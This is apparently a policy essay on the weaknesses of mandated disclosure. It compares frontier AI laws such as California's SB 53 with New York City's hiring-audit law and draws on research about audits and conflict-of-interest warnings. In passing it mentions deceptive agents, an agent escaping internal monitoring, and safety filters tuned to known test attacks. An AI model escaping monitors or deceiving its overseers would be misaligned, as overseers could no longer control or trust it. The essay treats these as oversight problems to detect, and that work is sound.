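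Several companies define risk by comparison with their competitors, which is even less precise. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available, but the baseline can rise with each release. If each new model may carry up to 10% more risk than the riskiest one on the market, the accepted risk could more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without any company breaking its own rule. A fixed limit alongside the relative one would cap this increase.

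### The developer decides whether the duty applies

The clearest evidence on this question comes from hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, post the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers had obeyed. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audit results and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

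Of 391 employers checked, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The researchers could not say whether any of the roughly 95% of employers who appeared to be breaking the law actually were. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people have reached. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how they described their own decisions. Nobody outside the company can check that description. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell a violation from an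 exemption.

They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. For example, the employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have put the audit where the students didn't find it. It might also have received a bad result and withheld it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that it had no duty to post one.

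The sample consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, the law was only a few months old, and the students could not see notices that employers send after someone applies. A later, more thorough search took hundreds of hours and had found only 116 audits by November 2024 (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Here too, much of that software may be exempt.

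Frontier AI laws are clearer about which companies they cover, since a company can't easily deny that it used 10^26 operations or earned $500 million. But the developer still decides whether a new version is "substantially modified", whether a threshold applies to a coding model, and whether a deceptive agent has "materially" raised the risk of catastrophe. If a developer reports no incidents to California for a year, the state may not know whether there were none, the developer failed to notice them, or it judged them all too minor to report.

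Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by what a system is for, regardless of how an employer says it uses the output, and putting all audits in one public repository. Legislators could also require developers to file a regular incident return, even when they have nothing to report. Each developer would state how many events it had considered, how many it had judged reportable, and why it had ruled out the most serious of the rest. A company that wrongly exempted itself would then have made a specific false statement.

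### Nobody verifies the claim

Enforcement of Local Law 144 relies on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they wrote. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later audited the city's enforcement. His office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own review had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 are unproven, but the size of the gap suggests that the city's review was cursory. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints. A summary reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the city had most trouble when employers disclosed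 nothing. Officials were looking for violations in the disclosures, which could not reveal the worst violators because those employers had not published any.

ARI makes the same criticism of SB 53. California has no systematic way to check whether a developer follows its framework, so the attorney general must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI expects the state to catch only fairly blatant violations. That fits the first year, when the best-documented complaints were about obvious omissions from a published report.

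An audit would help, unless the developer chooses and pays a lenient auditor, but an audit can itself be a formality. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made this case in *The Audit Society* (1997), after British governments had extended auditing to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. Such audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassure everyone but may not change the quality of the work.

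Illinois's audits could become performative, because the auditor will mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework. If a framework requires a monthly review of internal agents' activity, an auditor could confirm from the minutes that 12 meetings took place without learning whether the reviewers would recognise an escaped agent. New York City's law has a similar weakness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law does not specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

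To keep an audit from becoming a ritual, the auditor has to test the result as well as the procedure. The auditor could have an agent try something forbidden in a safe copy of the developer's system, without warning the monitoring team, and record how long the team took to notice. If OpenAI had run such a drill before July 2026, it might have learned that nobody was watching closely enough.

### No reader has the skill or power to respond

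In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford listed ten limits of transparency. They argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that a company can bury an important fact under a mass of others. They also warn that transparency without power can do harm, because people who learn of a danger and then see nothing happen may become cynical and stop paying attention.

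Job seekers in New York lacked the skill to use audit reports and had little power to act on them. Trained students looking for an audit report clicked through 19 web pages on average, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even a well-informed applicant had no comparable figures for human recruiters, who might be more biased than the software.

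A plain warning does not always help either. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied what happens when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed how much money was in each, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and some of the estimators they advised saw a note in large bold type telling them so.

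The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **An accurate guess** | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| **A high guess, without disclosure** | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| **A high guess, with disclosure** | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, so estimators had to discount it by a further $4 just to be no worse off than without the warning. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little. They suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and may also feel morally permitted to mislead someone who "has been warned". The same researchers examined both explanations in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

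Warnings also failed in a simpler experiment that Cain describes in a dissertation. He and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to guess too high, or too low. Others saw a vaguer warning, like those in financial small print. The students' estimates followed the misleading figure, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

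Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when people get feedback on the advice or can punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often knew the true value within a narrow range, so bad advice was plainly dishonest, whereas a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that disclosure can still make matters worse, but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

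AI developers are more like the doctor, because a company that rates its risk as "very low" usually believes it. If the company discloses that it designed and graded its own tests, readers may not discount the results enough, and staff may feel less need to find harder tests. The experiments involved students and coins, so they can only suggest that this might happen. But both sides of the dispute agree that disclosure works better when someone can show that a statement was wrong.

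The remedy is to decide who will read each disclosure a law requires and what that reader can do about it. The public can use a list of products that a filter does not cover. Detailed results should go to a body with expert staff and the authority to demand a fix. Under SB 53, California's emergency agency receives summaries of internal risks, but ARI points out that the law includes no mechanism for an emergency response if a summary is alarming.

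### Breaking the rule costs less than following it

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their bias figures but does not ban biased software. Other laws restrict discrimination, so an employer that posts a bad audit may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Fines for not posting are $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost much more, and that lawyers may advise employers to risk the fine. The one settlement over hiring software that they cite was for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines, but an employer had little reason to expect any fine when nobody was complaining.

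Auditors described this behaviour in interviews for a companion study. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Another employer took down a report that showed possible bias in two areas, though it may simply have stopped using the software.

A frontier developer could make the same calculation. Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue, and publishing a bad test result would delay a release and cost it $50 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for leaving the result out is $1 million, so omitting it is far cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for this company. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected penalty is $60 million, so publishing is cheaper. This calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, which may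 matter more than the fine. It also assumes that the company has run the test, and a strict duty to publish may discourage testing.

Legislators can discourage concealment by tying penalties to revenue. They can also make candour less risky. Wright and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, so that an employer would not face other penalties merely for publishing an honest audit.

### The measure becomes the target

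American regulators use a rule of thumb that an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Local Law 144 does not mention this rule, but the audits it requires must report the same ratio. Wright and colleagues analysed 13 audits containing 386 of these ratios, and only nine were below 0.8.

These good results probably don't represent hiring software in general. Auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Employers with good results were probably more likely to publish them, and some may also have chosen what to count so that they would meet the threshold.

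Missing data can make a ratio unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the tool just passes. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the software advanced 50 women out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all 50 were men, it rises to 1. An audit that leaves these people out can report a pass that the full data might not support, and Gerchick and colleagues found that this could be true of many of the tools.

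Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. AI developers already tune their models to well-known capability tests, and they could do the same with a published safety test. A filter might learn to recognise the 500 attacks in the test and still miss a simple variation on one of them.

One remedy is for outside evaluators to keep a second set of tests that the developer never sees. If a filter blocks 99% of the known attacks but only 80% of the hidden ones, the 19-point gap roughly measures how far the developer has fitted the filter to the known attacks. Evaluators would have to replace the hidden tests regularly, because a developer could learn about them from repeated results.

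### Can weak disclosure improve?

Disclosure that starts out weak can still be useful. Even ARI accepts that a promise a company wrote itself may bind it, and California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own statements about its monitoring.

People can also learn from producing a report. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 severely, but they think it has made employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told them that it no longer uses such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still uses them elsewhere. The law also gave auditors work and experience. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of the audits only because some employers had published them.

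Vague commitments also have advantages. A developer that must promise exact tests a year ahead may end up running obsolete ones, and a company that expects to be punished for every changed threshold may set none. SaferAI acknowledges that flexible frameworks suit a company that is still learning to manage new risks. But they are much less suitable for holding that company to account, which is how SB 53 uses them.

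The remaining argument is that legislators and regulators can tighten a weak rule once they know more. Illinois did this when it added audits to California's approach. In New York City, the enforcement agency agreed to most of the state comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But the agency agreed more than two years after the law took effect, while the next frontier model may arrive within months, and it did so only because the comptroller had audited its enforcement.

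Whether disclosure is getting better or settling into a routine is something outsiders can measure:

| What to compare | Sign of improvement | Sign of a formality |
|---|---|---|
| **Successive frameworks** | More numbers and firm promises | "Will" turns into "may" |
| **Published test results** | Some clear failures, with what the developer did next | Nearly every result just passes |
| **Developers' reports and outside reviews** | Reviewers find fewer omissions although they search as hard | Reviewers keep finding the same kinds of omission |
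| **Results and release dates** | Bad results delay some releases | Releases keep to schedule whatever the results |
| **Reports and regulators' actions** | Regulators ask questions and demand changes | Regulators file the reports |

Some of these signs could mislead. Fewer omissions might mean that reviewers had less access, and a company could publish a few harmless failures to look honest. Researchers would need to follow several signs over a few years, using the same method each time. They already have a baseline for frameworks, because SaferAI published its criteria, scores and the reasons for each score.

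Both framework revisions that SaferAI tracked in 2025 were for the worse, but neither company yet had to justify its changes publicly. Developers whose frameworks date from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, must review them by early 2027 and explain any material change. Anyone will then be able to compare the old wording with the new.
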